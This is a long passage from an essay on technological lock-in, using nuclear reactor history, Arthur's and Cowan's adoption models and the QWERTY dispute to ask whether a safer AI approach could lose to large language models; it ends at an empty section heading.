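# Why safer technologies lose to established designs, and whether this could happen in AI

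## Background: paradigms, incumbents and three kinds of safety

Engineers can usually do a job in several ways, but one usually ends up with most of the market, and it need not be the safest. Nuclear power is the best-known case. Water-cooled reactors became dominant, while governments and utilities dropped or neglected designs cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid sodium, some of which had advocates who thought them safer. In *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put gas-cooled reactors at about 3 per cent of those in commercial operation. The economist Robin Cowan attributed the success of water cooling to an early lead rather than merit, though others dispute this. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, where most of the money and skill goes into one approach, making language models larger.

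### Paradigms, products and incumbents

Giovanni Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, borrowed the word "paradigm" from the philosophy of science to describe an outlook that engineers share, consisting of a set of procedures, a view of which problems are relevant, and the specific knowledge needed to solve them. He added that each paradigm has its own concept of progress. For example, an engineer who expects uranium to run short will judge a reactor by how much new fuel it makes, while one who has to undersell coal will judge it by the price of its electricity. Both views had a following in the early decades of nuclear power. Gary Vine (2011), in *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, a paper for a US government commission, recalls a strong sense at the time that natural uranium was scarce.

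A paradigm outlasts the individual products built within it. The IAEA describes the American AP-1000, the European EPR and the Korean APR-1400 as advances on one conventional design, the pressurized water reactor. The agency also distinguishes "evolutionary" from "innovative" designs, which fits Dosi's idea fairly well, though it does not cite him. An evolutionary design improves on current plants through small to moderate changes and needs at most engineering work and confirmatory tests. An innovative design rests on a conceptual change, so it needs substantial research and possibly a prototype before anyone can sell it. A utility choosing between the two can estimate the cost of the evolutionary design but not that of the innovative one.

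The concept of a paradigm is closely related to that of a "dominant design", the configuration that most makers of a product settle on, which William Abernathy and James Utterback described in 1978. As Murmann and Frenken (2006) summarise the claim, once a dominant design arrives, research effort shifts from inventing new products to finding better ways of making the accepted one. Cimoli and Dosi say the two concepts largely overlap, which is fair, but a paradigm is a way of working that can include more than one such design. Work on water-cooled reactors, for example, includes both pressurized and boiling water designs.

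The incumbent is the design that already has most of the users, money and skills, and rules that favor it. Specialists in molten salt reactors have a paradigm, with shared problems and methods, but their design has never been the incumbent anywhere.

### Inherent, passive and added safety

A builder can use inherent, passive or added safety to protect a house from fire. Inherent safety means the hazard is absent, as with a concrete floor, which does not burn. Passive safety is protection that works without power, machinery or operators, such as plasterboard around timber beams, which holds back the heat for a while. Added safety is a separate device or procedure that must work when called on, such as a sprinkler in a house with bare timber beams, which protects the house if the valve opens and the water main has pressure.

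Trevor Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* draws the same distinctions for chemical works. Someone or something has to turn on a water spray, and even then the valves may stick. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a non-flammable material removes the need for either protection.

For reactors the standard wording is the IAEA's, in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). It is strict about inherent safety, which it treats as absolute: no failure and no change of circumstances can bring the hazard back. A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong in it. Everything short of that the agency calls engineered safety, passive or active, and engineered safety can always fail in principle. ("Added safety", as used here, covers the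 agency's active systems together with the procedures that staff must follow.)

The IAEA ranked passive safety systems in four categories. The top category has no moving parts or fluids, as with the metal cladding around nuclear fuel. In the second, only a fluid moves, such as water that circulates because it is hotter at the bottom than at the top. The third includes moving mechanical parts, such as spring-loaded relief valves. The lowest allows an outside signal and a battery to start the process, which then runs on gravity or stored pressure. The agency warned that a high rank does not guarantee reliability. Some of the experts who drafted the definitions hesitated to call check valves passive, even though the valves need no power, because they did not trust them enough.

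The IAEA also applied what it called a sanity test, under which no definition could classify Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as "inherently safe" based on what was known before their accidents in 1979 and 1986. A power reactor contains radioactive material that gives off heat, a capacity for runaway power, and often high pressures or reactive chemicals. To be inherently safe as a whole, it would have to be free of all these hazards, which the IAEA judged apparently impossible at practical sizes. A design should therefore be called inherently safe only with respect to a particular hazard. In *Inherently Safer Design* (2012), Dennis Hendershot makes the same point about chemical plants. He adds that a change which reduces one hazard will affect others and may introduce new ones, which is what much of the dispute over reactors is about.

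### Kletz's rule

Inherent safety as a design method came out of an accident. In 1974 a temporary pipe connection failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. About 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded, killing 28 people, according to NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, an article from the American society of professional engineers. Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, asked why the plant had held so much cyclohexane. He answered that the process was inefficient. Only a small part of the raw material reacted on each pass, so the plant had to hold a large stock and keep recirculating it. The title of his 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", became the rule. Before adding alarms and sprays, a designer should ask whether the plant needs the dangerous material, or so much of it.

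Following the rule sometimes saves money, because a smaller stock needs smaller vessels. In other cases it reduces performance. In Kletz's example of helium purification, a bed of cold carbon can explode if oxygen builds up in it. Using silica gel instead removes this danger but makes purification less efficient. Sometimes the rule cannot be followed at all. People buy petrol because it burns, so, as Hendershot observes, no process for making it will remove the fire hazard.

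Kletz also asked why safer plants were spreading so slowly. His main example was Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation and similar jobs. It worked and could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment, but very few units were in use, even inside the company that had invented it. Plant managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable, though the machine ran no faster than an ordinary centrifuge. Project engineers thought the saving was too small, compared with the cost of a whole plant, to justify the risk of delay. Companies had also reorganised around separate businesses, so there might be no central department left to pay for a trial. Kletz noticed a parallel in nuclear power, where speakers at a conference expected utilities to choose improved versions of known systems over a small, inherently safer reactor. Kletz was an advocate for safer designs, and he offers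 no operating data to answer the managers' doubts. He did concede that Higee has more moving parts than the equipment it replaces.

### How a reactor works, and why it stays hot

Most power reactors make steam to drive a turbine, much as a coal plant does. The heat comes from fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, usually uranium-235, and the nucleus splits into two unequal parts, releasing energy and a few more neutrons. If on average one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. The first reactor, which ran in a Chicago squash court in 1942, used cadmium rods.

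Three materials largely define a reactor. The fuel contains the atoms that split. The moderator slows the neutrons, since slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. The coolant carries the heat away. One substance can do two of these jobs, but the combinations are limited because only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nick Touran explains in *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (2020) that only a handful of arrangements will sustain a chain reaction with natural uranium. Graphite works as the moderator if it is very pure. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, so a reactor moderated by it needs enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235.

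Unlike a coal plant, which stops making heat when the fire goes out, a nuclear reactor keeps making heat after it is shut down. The US energy department's training text *Decay Heat* (1992) treats this as a problem unique to nuclear power. The control rods stop the fission, but the fragments of atoms already split are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay.

Suppose a reactor produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, enough for roughly 1,000 MW of electricity. Touran (2011) puts decay heat at 6 to 7 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown:

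3,000 MW × 0.06 = 180 MW, and 3,000 MW × 0.07 = 210 MW.

It falls quickly at first and then slowly. Nuclear Power Training's *Decay Heat* gives about 2 per cent within the first hour, or 60 MW, and 1 per cent within the first day:

3,000 MW × 0.01 = 30 MW.

A full day after the operators switched the reactor off, 30 MW of decay heat will still boil away about 13 kilograms of water a second, or nearly 50 tonnes an hour, since turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 2.26 megajoules. Published figures for decay heat immediately after shutdown differ a little, partly because it depends on how hard and how long the reactor has been running. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, gives about 6.5 per cent of full power, while the energy department's *Reactor Operation Summary* (1993) gives about 5 per cent.

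If nothing removes this heat, the fuel melts. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami cut off the electric power and with it the final means of removing decay heat, as Japan's atomic energy agency explains in *Calculation of Decay Heat Causing Core Meltdown*. Pumps with emergency generators are added safety, while natural circulation is passive safety. For natural circulation to work, the hot core has to sit well below the place where the water cools. Kletz pointed out that the core at Three Mile Island was only a little below the steam generators, and that steam filled loops in the pipes and blocked the flow. He estimated that a better layout could remove 25 per cent of full power by convection alone. For the reactor in the example above, that is 750 MW, several times what it needs to remove just after shutdown.

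Five families of reactor come up in the chapters that follow.

- The light water reactor uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator, and is the incumbent in nuclear power. In the pressurized type the water passes its heat to separate steam generators, while in the boiling type steam from the core goes straight to the turbine.
- The heavy water reactor uses water whose hydrogen is almost all deuterium, a heavier form that absorbs very few neutrons. It can therefore run on natural uranium, with no enrichment plant.
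- The gas graphite reactor has a graphite moderator and a gas, carbon dioxide or helium, as coolant. Most of those still in commercial operation are British carbon dioxide plants, which are due to close.
- The molten salt reactor, in the version that matters here, has its fuel dissolved in a hot liquid salt that also serves as coolant. It descends from an American military project for nuclear-powered aircraft, and the civilian programme that followed also came to an end.
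- The sodium-cooled breeder has little or no moderator, runs on fast neutrons, and makes more fuel than it uses. Liquid sodium lets it work at high temperature and low pressure, but sodium is chemically very reactive and becomes strongly radioactive in use.

### How a language model is made

In AI, the incumbent is the large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers make one in two main stages. In pretraining, they run a huge amount of text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks.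 The second stage, reinforcement learning, trains it to do so, usually after some training on sample answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a reward from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. Developers choose the data and the rewards but do not write the behaviour itself, and they learn much of what the model does by testing it.

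### The argument in five premises

The fear that AI will repeat the history of the nuclear reactor combines at least five claims, though people who share it tend to present them as one. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true.

1. A rival design was safer. The comparison has to name the hazards and take in the whole plant, since a design can do away with high pressure and bring in a coolant that burns.
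2. The rival could have done the job at a bearable cost. The safety cost is whatever the safer design gives up in performance, price or time; writers on AI call it the alignment tax.
3. The rival lost for reasons other than merit. Cowan's thesis supports this premise, and Vine gives the opposing view, that the early demonstration projects helped weed out options that were too difficult, less safe or uneconomic.
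4. The loss was hard to reverse. Low sales are not enough to show this: there has to be lock-in, a state in which adopters keep choosing the incumbent because switching costs each of them more than it returns.
5. The same causes act on AI, and AI has a safer approach to lose. These are separate claims, because a field can pour nearly everything into one method without any safer method having been available.

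## Increasing returns: how a worse design can take the whole market

A better design can lose for reasons other than merit only if a rival's small early lead grows into a permanent one. Economists usually explain this by increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive the more people have used it. One source of increasing returns is experience. For example, engineers improved supersonic aircraft quickly once they had real ones in the air. Another source is other users. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a track gauge, which is more useful to a railway if connecting railways use it too.

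The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how a worse design can take the whole market in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Getting it into a journal took six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper. The 1989 journal version has more than 13,000 citations, according to Scott Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

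### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Each adopter keeps the old machine until it wears out, then has to choose A or B without waiting for either to improve, and stay with that choice. Adopters know exactly what each technology would give them on the day they choose. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price to win customers.

Half the adopters are R-types, who like A better, and half are S-types, who like B better. To this personal liking the model adds a gain proportional to the number of people who have already chosen the same technology:

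| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of past adoptions of A and B, a_R is what an R-type would get from A if nobody else had adopted it, and r is what each past adoption adds for an R-type. The other letters work the same way.

An R-type deserts A when B pays more, that is, when b_R + r × n_B is greater than a_R + r × n_A. Rearranging gives the lead that B needs:

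n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

By the same steps, an S-type deserts B when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Only the size of the lead matters, whatever the size of the market. Once the lead is large enough for one type of adopter to abandon the design it prefers, everyone who arrives afterwards chooses the leading design. This widens the lead further and locks in the market.

The order in which people enter the market decides which design takes it over. Arthur treats that order as random because it depends on "small events" that an observer cannot know, such as when somebody's old machine breaks down.

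### A worked example

Suppose R-type adopters get a payoff of 10 from A and 7 from B, S-type adopters get 6 from A and 8 from B, and each past adoption of a technology adds 1 to its payoff for both types. A is the better technology on average, with a starting payoff of (10 + 6) / 2 = 8, compared with (7 + 8) / 2 = 7.5 for B.

R-types switch to B once B's lead is more than 10 − 7 = 3, so B needs to be 4 ahead. S-types switch to A once A's lead is more than 8 − 6 = 2, so A needs to be 3 ahead. (An adopter who would do equally well from either stays with the one their type first preferred.) Until then, each R-type who arrives adds one to A's lead and each S-type takes one away. A's lead starts at 0 and goes up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses until it reaches +3 or −4, after which both types choose the leading design.

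Let p(d) be the probability that A ends up with the market when its lead is d. The next adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down, so

p(d) = ½ p(d − 1) + ½ p(d + 1)

Each value of p is halfway between its neighbours, so p rises in a straight line from 0 at d = −4 to 1 at d = +3, in seven equal steps of 1/7. The starting point, d = 0, is four steps up, so A wins with probability 4/7 and loses with probability 3/7, or about 43 per cent. On average, one design wins after only 3 × 4 = 12 adoptions. This is known in probability theory as the gambler's ruin problem. If undecided adopters toss a coin, as in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, A's chance of losing drops only slightly, to 7/17, or 41 per cent.

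A head start changes the odds a good deal. If somebody has bought two of B before the market opens, perhaps for their own reasons, A starts at −2. It is then only two steps from the bottom, so it wins with probability 2/7 and loses about 71 per cent of the time.

When B takes the market, each R-type ends up 3 units worse off than if A had taken it, and each S-type 2 units better off. The average loss is small, at half a unit. But Arthur notes that the loss can be larger if the two technologies improve at different rates, because the market may drop the one that would have improved faster.

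The result is also hard to undo. At the start, a subsidy of 5 on A would have persuaded every S-type to choose it. By the time B is 24 ahead, even an R-type gets 21 more from B than from A, so the same subsidy has no effect.

A design can take the whole market this way only if its returns keep rising. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites, so wider use makes it less attractive and other technologies keep a share. Two competing technologies can also both survive if the gains from experience level off. Arthur expected most ways of generating power to share the market, but he seems to have been comparing nuclear plants with coal and dams, not one reactor design with another.

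### Cowan's version: a bad first trial

The adopters in Arthur's model know what they are buying, but buyers of a new kind of reactor do not. Robin Cowan, who used the history of nuclear power to illustrate Arthur's results in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), also worked on a version with uncertainty. It is based on the "multi-armed bandit", a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player has to choose the order of pulls that gives the greatest expected winnings, counting later winnings for less. In Cowan's version, as Liebowitz and Margolis summarise it in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the arms are technologies, and each trial both improves the technology and shows more about how good it is.

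Uncertainty alone can make the better design lose, even when the planner makes no errors. Suppose a planner is ordering a long series of power plants, one at a time, and gives each plant 10 per cent less weight than the one before. Six in ten plants of design B run well. Design A is new, and the planner thinks it equally likely that eight in ten A plants would run well or only two in ten. The first A plant therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running well, but the planner should still build it, because if it does run well, it would be worth building more.

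Now suppose that it runs badly. The probability that A is excellent falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and the probability that a second A would run well is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Ordering another A instead of a B would sacrifice 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28 of a good plant. A good result would only bring the planner back to even odds, a position worth at most 0.8 of a good plant, so the knowledge gained is worth no more than 0.9 × 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.23. The planner therefore switches to B, and never goes back because building more B plants provides no information about A. If A was in fact excellent, there was a one in five chance of this happening on the first trial alone. Adding Cowan's increasing returns makes the problem worse, because B then improves with every order while A does not.

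A private buyer would do worse than the planner. A utility that needs a single plant compares 50 per cent with 60 per cent and orders B, because other companies would get most of the benefit of testing A. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a planner who counts the value of experiments to later buyers might avoid some bad lock-ins.

Cowan's notes include what looks like a real case of a bad first trial. In the 1950s, the British nuclear engineer Christopher Hinton reminded a United Nations conference of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure steam engine, whose cast-iron boiler blew up and killed eight men. Hinton thought the explosion had set back the steam engine by many years. High-pressure steam later returned, so this was a long delay rather than lock-in.

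It is hard to say which technology is "better." Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the one that survived, but nobody can observe the benefit of a technology that was never developed. Liebowitz and Margolis go further and argue that a technology's advantage has no meaning apart from what people have learned by using it.

### Where safety drops out

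Arthur defines an adopter's payoff as the value of the output minus the cost of the inputs. Neither figure includes injuries to neighbours if a plant explodes.

Suppose that in the worked example A is also the safer technology. Each A does harm worth 1 to outsiders on average, and each B does harm worth 4. Counting outsiders as well as adopters, A is now ahead by 7 to 3.5, instead of 8 to 7.5. But the adopters' own payoffs have not changed, so the market still locks in at +3 or −4, and the safer technology still loses three times in seven. If the law made adopters pay for the harm, R-types would get 9 from A and 3 from B, while S-types would get 5 from A and 4 from B. Every adopter of either type would then choose A from the start.

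A safer design can lose even without increasing returns if the harm it prevents would fall on people other than the buyer. If the safer design, A, gave every adopter one unit less than B, everybody would buy B, whatever order they arrived in. So a safer design's loss is not in itself evidence of lock-in. It may only show that the design was worse for its buyers and that its safety benefited other people.

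Buyers do bear part of the harm, since a utility whose reactor is wrecked has to do without it. But severe accidents are rare, and buyers may have to choose before any have happened. Suppose one design has a severe accident once in 1,000 plant-years and another once in 10,000, and that 100 plants of each have run for ten years. The more dangerous design still has a 37 per cent chance of a clean record, and the safer one about 90 per cent. A third of the time, neither has had an accident, so buyers can't tell from the records which is safer, though by then they know a good deal about price and reliability. About one time in ten, the safer design has had an accident, which may be enough to drive it off the market.

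### The keyboard dispute

The main dispute about lock-in has been over typewriters. In the 1870s Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the QWERTY pattern to stop his typewriter's bars from jamming, and Remington began producing the machine. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned QWERTY, and schools taught it. In 1932 August Dvorak designed another layout. According to one report Arthur cites, it was 35 per cent faster, but it never caught on.

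*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. AcaWiki's summary of the article lists his three causes: technical interrelatedness (a typist's skill and the keyboard have to match), economies of scale, and "quasi-irreversibility" (retraining typists is expensive). Nobody learned the rival Dvorak layout because Dvorak machines were hard to find, and the lack of trained typists kept them scarce. David repeated a claim that retraining paid for itself within ten days. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

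Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the old typing experiments and the ergonomic studies and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse. Most of the claims for the Dvorak layout came from Dvorak himself, who owned the patent and was the US Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies when the Navy ran a test that favoured his layout during the Second World War. Neil Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its French and German relatives, AZERTY and QWERTZ, were efficient answers to users' needs and the technical problems of their time. The critics have the stronger case on the facts. Without good evidence that the Dvorak keyboard is faster, QWERTY shows at most that a standard can last.

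### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for general readers in Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past shapes the present, calling this hard to quibble with. But they object to the further claim that markets get stuck with choices that no longer make sense. To separate the two claims, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrate with the contest between VHS and Beta video recorders.

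- First degree, or harmless: early events decide the outcome, but the outcome is as good as any other. This would be the case if VHS and Beta were equally good and the market happened to settle on VHS.
- Second degree, or unlucky: the choice turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known this at the time. This would be the case if Beta had later proved capable of a much better picture that early buyers had no way to foresee.
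- Third degree, or avoidable: people knew enough to do better, and had a workable way to do it, but did not. This would be the case if most buyers had preferred Beta but each, not knowing that the others did too, had bought VHS.

They count only avoidable errors as market failures, and say that nobody has convincingly documented one. By that standard, the planner who gives up on design A after one bad trial has been unlucky, however much better A was.

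The history of video recorders supports them. In four reviews, a consumer magazine judged the VHS picture better twice, judged the Beta picture better once, and found no difference once, though IIASA's account of Arthur's work still describes Beta as technically better. Sony put Beta on sale in 1975 with one-hour tapes and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA released a VHS machine that recorded for four hours. Buyers preferred VHS despite Beta's head start, and within months it was outselling Beta in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

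They dispute how Arthur's theory treats foresight and ownership. In another of his examples, the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice once enough people have it. Adopters who knew this and expected a large market would all choose B from the start. If they did not know, someone who did could buy the rights to B and pay the first customers to take it.

Ownership would matter in the worked example above. When A and B have equal numbers of adopters, an S-type prefers B by 2, so an owner of A would have to offer slightly more than 2 to win one over. The payment falls to slightly more than 1 when A is one adopter ahead, and to a token amount when A is two ahead. The owner could therefore lock in the whole market for little more than 3 units, even if the first three adopters were all S-types. An owner of B would need a little over 6 to win four R-types in a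 row, so in this example A, the better technology, is also cheaper to promote.

This answer is weaker when the advantage is safety. An owner will pay to establish a technology if customers will later pay for its advantages, but people who live near a plant are not its customers. Liebowitz and Margolis list the usual reasons why markets might miss the best path, including that some markets do not exist and that "some of the affected parties are not yet born". They treat these as exceptions, but such conditions are close to normal for nuclear accidents and long-lived waste.

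### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, complained that the three degrees of path dependence rank outcomes, whereas path dependence is a property of the process. A process is path dependent if its history has a lasting effect on its outcome, and that outcome may be good, bad or indifferent.

David also argued that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined avoidable error so narrowly that almost nothing could qualify, because sensible people would already have made any change that left everybody better off after paying all the costs of organising it. He used "lock-in" to mean a stable situation that people cannot leave without an outside shock, and he counted the cost of leaving as part of the loss. For example, at the end of the 1990s companies spent heavily on repairing programs that might have failed in the year 2000. Patching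 the old code may well have been the cheapest option by then, but programs and data formats designed differently might have been trivial to modify. He advised governments to avoid picking winners and to try to delay commitment until people know more.

David is right that a choice can be sensible today and still leave people worse off than a different earlier choice would have. But his argument does not show that any particular loser was better, and Liebowitz and Margolis make a point about this that matters for reactors. Arthur suggested that steam cars, properly developed, might have been preferable to petrol ones, citing a 1970 NASA study that estimated the weight would be about the same and the fuel cost no higher. Liebowitz and Margolis say nobody can refute a similar claim about electric cars, because nobody knows what engineers would have learned from another century of work on them,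 but that also means nobody can prove the claim.

### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can avoid this problem because they decide which option is worse. In "The Quest for QWERTY" (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people in a laboratory choose between competing platforms, each worth more to a user if others joined it. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes them as saying that in a laboratory they could fix which platform was inferior, control the size of its head start, and run the contest repeatedly. The market always went to the superior platform, according to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university.

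Later experiments reported in *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found similar results. When the platforms differed mainly in quality, the market tipped to the more efficient one, even where both could have survived in theory. *When Do Markets Tip?* (Hossain and Morgan, 2013) offers an explanation. Theory allows several outcomes if everyone is fully rational, but if people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about one another, even a small departure from full rationality leaves only one outcome in each case.

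The finding is less robust than it looks. Heggedal and Helland (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, got the same result at first, with groups moving almost perfectly to the better platform even when the worse one began as a monopoly. The result disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs that players receive when their choices do not match, even though this did not change which outcome paid best, which choice was less risky, or how much a player could be sure of getting. Whether a group leaves a worse platform can therefore depend on what its members earn while their choices do not match, and in a real industry nobody sets those earnings to make leaving easy.

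The laboratory markets also differ from the reactor market in ways that helped the better option. Players who started on the worse platform could leave it when another opened, but a utility keeps its reactor for decades. Players also saw the better platform's advantage in their own earnings, whereas most of the benefit of a safer reactor may go to people who have no say in which reactor is ordered.

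## Why the United States chose light water reactors

Robin Cowan argues that light water reactors won the market because the US Navy gave them a head start. The Navy wanted engines for submarines, and it paid for much of the early work on water-cooled reactors before power companies were ready to order any. The rivals Cowan considers in his argument are gas graphite and heavy water reactors, not molten salt reactors.

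### An engine for submarines

A diesel engine needs air, so a diesel submarine cannot stay deep for long. After the Second World War, the US Navy worked on three solutions: a snorkel, a closed-cycle diesel that ran on stored oxygen mixed with its own exhaust, and a nuclear reactor. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the reactor project, developed two designs at the same time, one cooled by pressurized water and the other by liquid sodium.

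According to Touran, engineers at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, had suggested water because neutrons travel only a fifth as far in it as in graphite, so the reactor could be small enough to fit in a submarine's hull, and because naval engineers already knew water systems well. Neither reason has much to do with cheap electricity. A graphite core's bulk is a serious drawback in a submarine but a minor one on land.

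Rickover at first preferred sodium as a coolant, which allowed silent electromagnetic pumps and very high thermal efficiency. To save time, he had a full-size prototype and a submarine built simultaneously for each design. The water-cooled prototype reached full power in May 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* put to sea in January 1955. The sodium prototype leaked because the sodium and the steel in its superheaters were incompatible, and the submarine *Seawolf* then leaked in the same way. Repairs were difficult because the coolant was so reactive and radioactive. The navy ran the *Seawolf* at reduced efficiency for a while, then replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one.

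Water won a fair contest at sea, but only against sodium and by the navy's criteria. While working on the navy's reactors, its contractors developed sealed pumps and valves, learned to weld thick stainless steel pipe, and tested how well materials withstood radiation. Builders of water-cooled power stations could use all of this, while builders of gas-cooled ones had to do much of the equivalent work themselves.

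Gas graphite reactors also had a military customer. John Lindberg, restating the lock-in argument in Nuclear Engineering International, points out that operators could refuel early gas-cooled and heavy water reactors while they were running, which suited them to making plutonium for bombs. Britain's first large nuclear station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 and made both plutonium and electricity. So none of the leading designs was developed for a customer whose main concern was safe, cheap power.

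### The hurry to build Shippingport

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In April 1950 the US government turned General Electric's (GE's) civilian project, a sodium-cooled breeder, into the *Seawolf* programme. Touran says this was partly because the civilian goal was proving harder than expected and partly because the military situation had become more urgent.

In Cowan's account, the Soviet bomb also made the government impatient to show the world a working American power reactor. The quickest way was to use what the navy had. When President Eisenhower's administration cut the funds for a prototype aircraft carrier reactor, officials converted the project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Rickover would rather have kept the carrier, but he offered the power station as a fallback that would at least provide information for a later carrier. The Atomic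 Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument.

Shippingport began operating in 1957. Its steam generators leaked, and pieces of one component broke off and lodged in the turbine, but overall it ran successfully. Its engineers also discovered that uranium oxide, a ceramic, made a surprisingly good fuel. But the plant was far too expensive to supply cheap electricity, with a capital cost about ten times that of an equivalent fossil fuel plant.

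In *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, a paper from the RAND research institute, Allen (1976) concluded that serving national prestige inevitably distorts a technology, and that governments should keep research separate from demonstration. Shippingport, whose design came from a ship, is a good example of both problems because it was both a research project and a showpiece.

The AEC did try other types. Its 1954 five-year plan funded Shippingport and four experimental reactors: a boiling water reactor, a sodium-cooled reactor with a graphite moderator, a reactor with fuel dissolved in water, and a breeder. The plan did not include a gas-cooled graphite reactor or a heavy water reactor.

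### Cost estimates that disagreed

Nobody in the 1950s knew which reactor would make the cheapest electricity. Cowan collects several attempts to find out. Industry teams studied the question between 1951 and 1953 and favoured light water, according to Theodore Stern's summary of their work. J. A. Lane later made estimates from data presented at the 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva. A third comparison, Project Size-Up, included figures for plants in the United States. The table gives their results in mills, or tenths of a cent, per kilowatt-hour.

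| Estimate | Light water | Other types |
|---|---|---|
| Industry teams, 1951–53 | 6.4 (boiling), 6.8 (pressurized) | 6.5 (fast breeder), 10.3 (sodium graphite) |
| Lane, from the 1955 Geneva data | 14.7 | 4.7 (gas graphite) |
| Project Size-Up, United States | 19.6 | 17.9 (gas graphite) |

The estimates for a single type of reactor vary by more than most of the gaps between types. They range from 6.4 to 19.6 mills for light water and from 4.7 to 17.9 for gas graphite. Stern warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of uncertainty. Lane's comparison was probably unfair to light water, because its water-cooled plants were fairly small and engineers expected larger plants to produce cheaper power. In Project Size-Up, gas graphite is ahead by only 9 per cent.

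In other studies, different designs came out best. Touran lists a 1953 study for the Tennessee Valley Authority that found the reactor with fuel dissolved in water the most promising. He also describes a group of utilities that needed a particularly economical reactor because their region had the cheapest coal. They spent more than a year comparing designs and chose one with a heavy water moderator and carbon dioxide coolant.

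Experts also tended to favor their employers' products. When the trade journal *Nucleonics* held a debate on reactor fuel in 1957, a vice president of Atomic Energy of Canada, which was developing heavy water reactors, argued for natural uranium. A speaker from Westinghouse, which had built the *Nautilus* reactor, argued for enriched uranium.

We can't tell from these figures whether gas graphite was cheaper. But no buyer could have been very confident that light water was cheaper, so the navy's head start may explain the choice.

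### Subsidies for Europe

The head start might have been limited to the United States if Europe had backed its own design. Six European countries were setting up a joint atomic energy body, Euratom, and the French hoped to use it to spread their gas graphite reactor across the continent. The United States offered Euratom subsidised reactors. According to Cowan, the subsidies applied only to types already tested in the United States, which gave a considerable advantage to Westinghouse, GE and their European subsidiaries. By the end of 1960, Westinghouse and GE had finished or started eight power reactors in Europe and the United States. By then the US Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction.

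Cowan describes how American utilities and Europeans then took each other's decisions as evidence that light water was good. The American utilities saw Europeans giving up their own gas graphite technology, and the Europeans saw American utilities ordering light water reactors, so neither group needed much operating experience of its own to become confident.

*Light Water* (1978), by Irvin Bupp, a former AEC official, and Jean-Claude Derian, his counterpart from the French programme, dates the end of the contest to 1967, when France sold its last gas graphite plant, to Spain. By the end of 1975, the only possible competitor left was Canada's heavy water reactor, the CANDU. By 1977, no manufacturer offered a gas graphite plant, according to the passages quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, a series by a supporter of nuclear power.

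Other historians also emphasize institutions. DeLeon's *Advanced Technology and Public Policy* (1979), which compares six national programmes, calls the American light water reactor largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme. Di Nucci's *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* traces the reactor's early success to military research and close ties between industry and government. This doesn't necessarily make the choice a bad one. DeLeon's earlier paper, *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies* (1976), found that any type of reactor needed such ties to spread widely. It also found that the most successful countries had usually developed several types.

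### Fixed prices and a rush of orders

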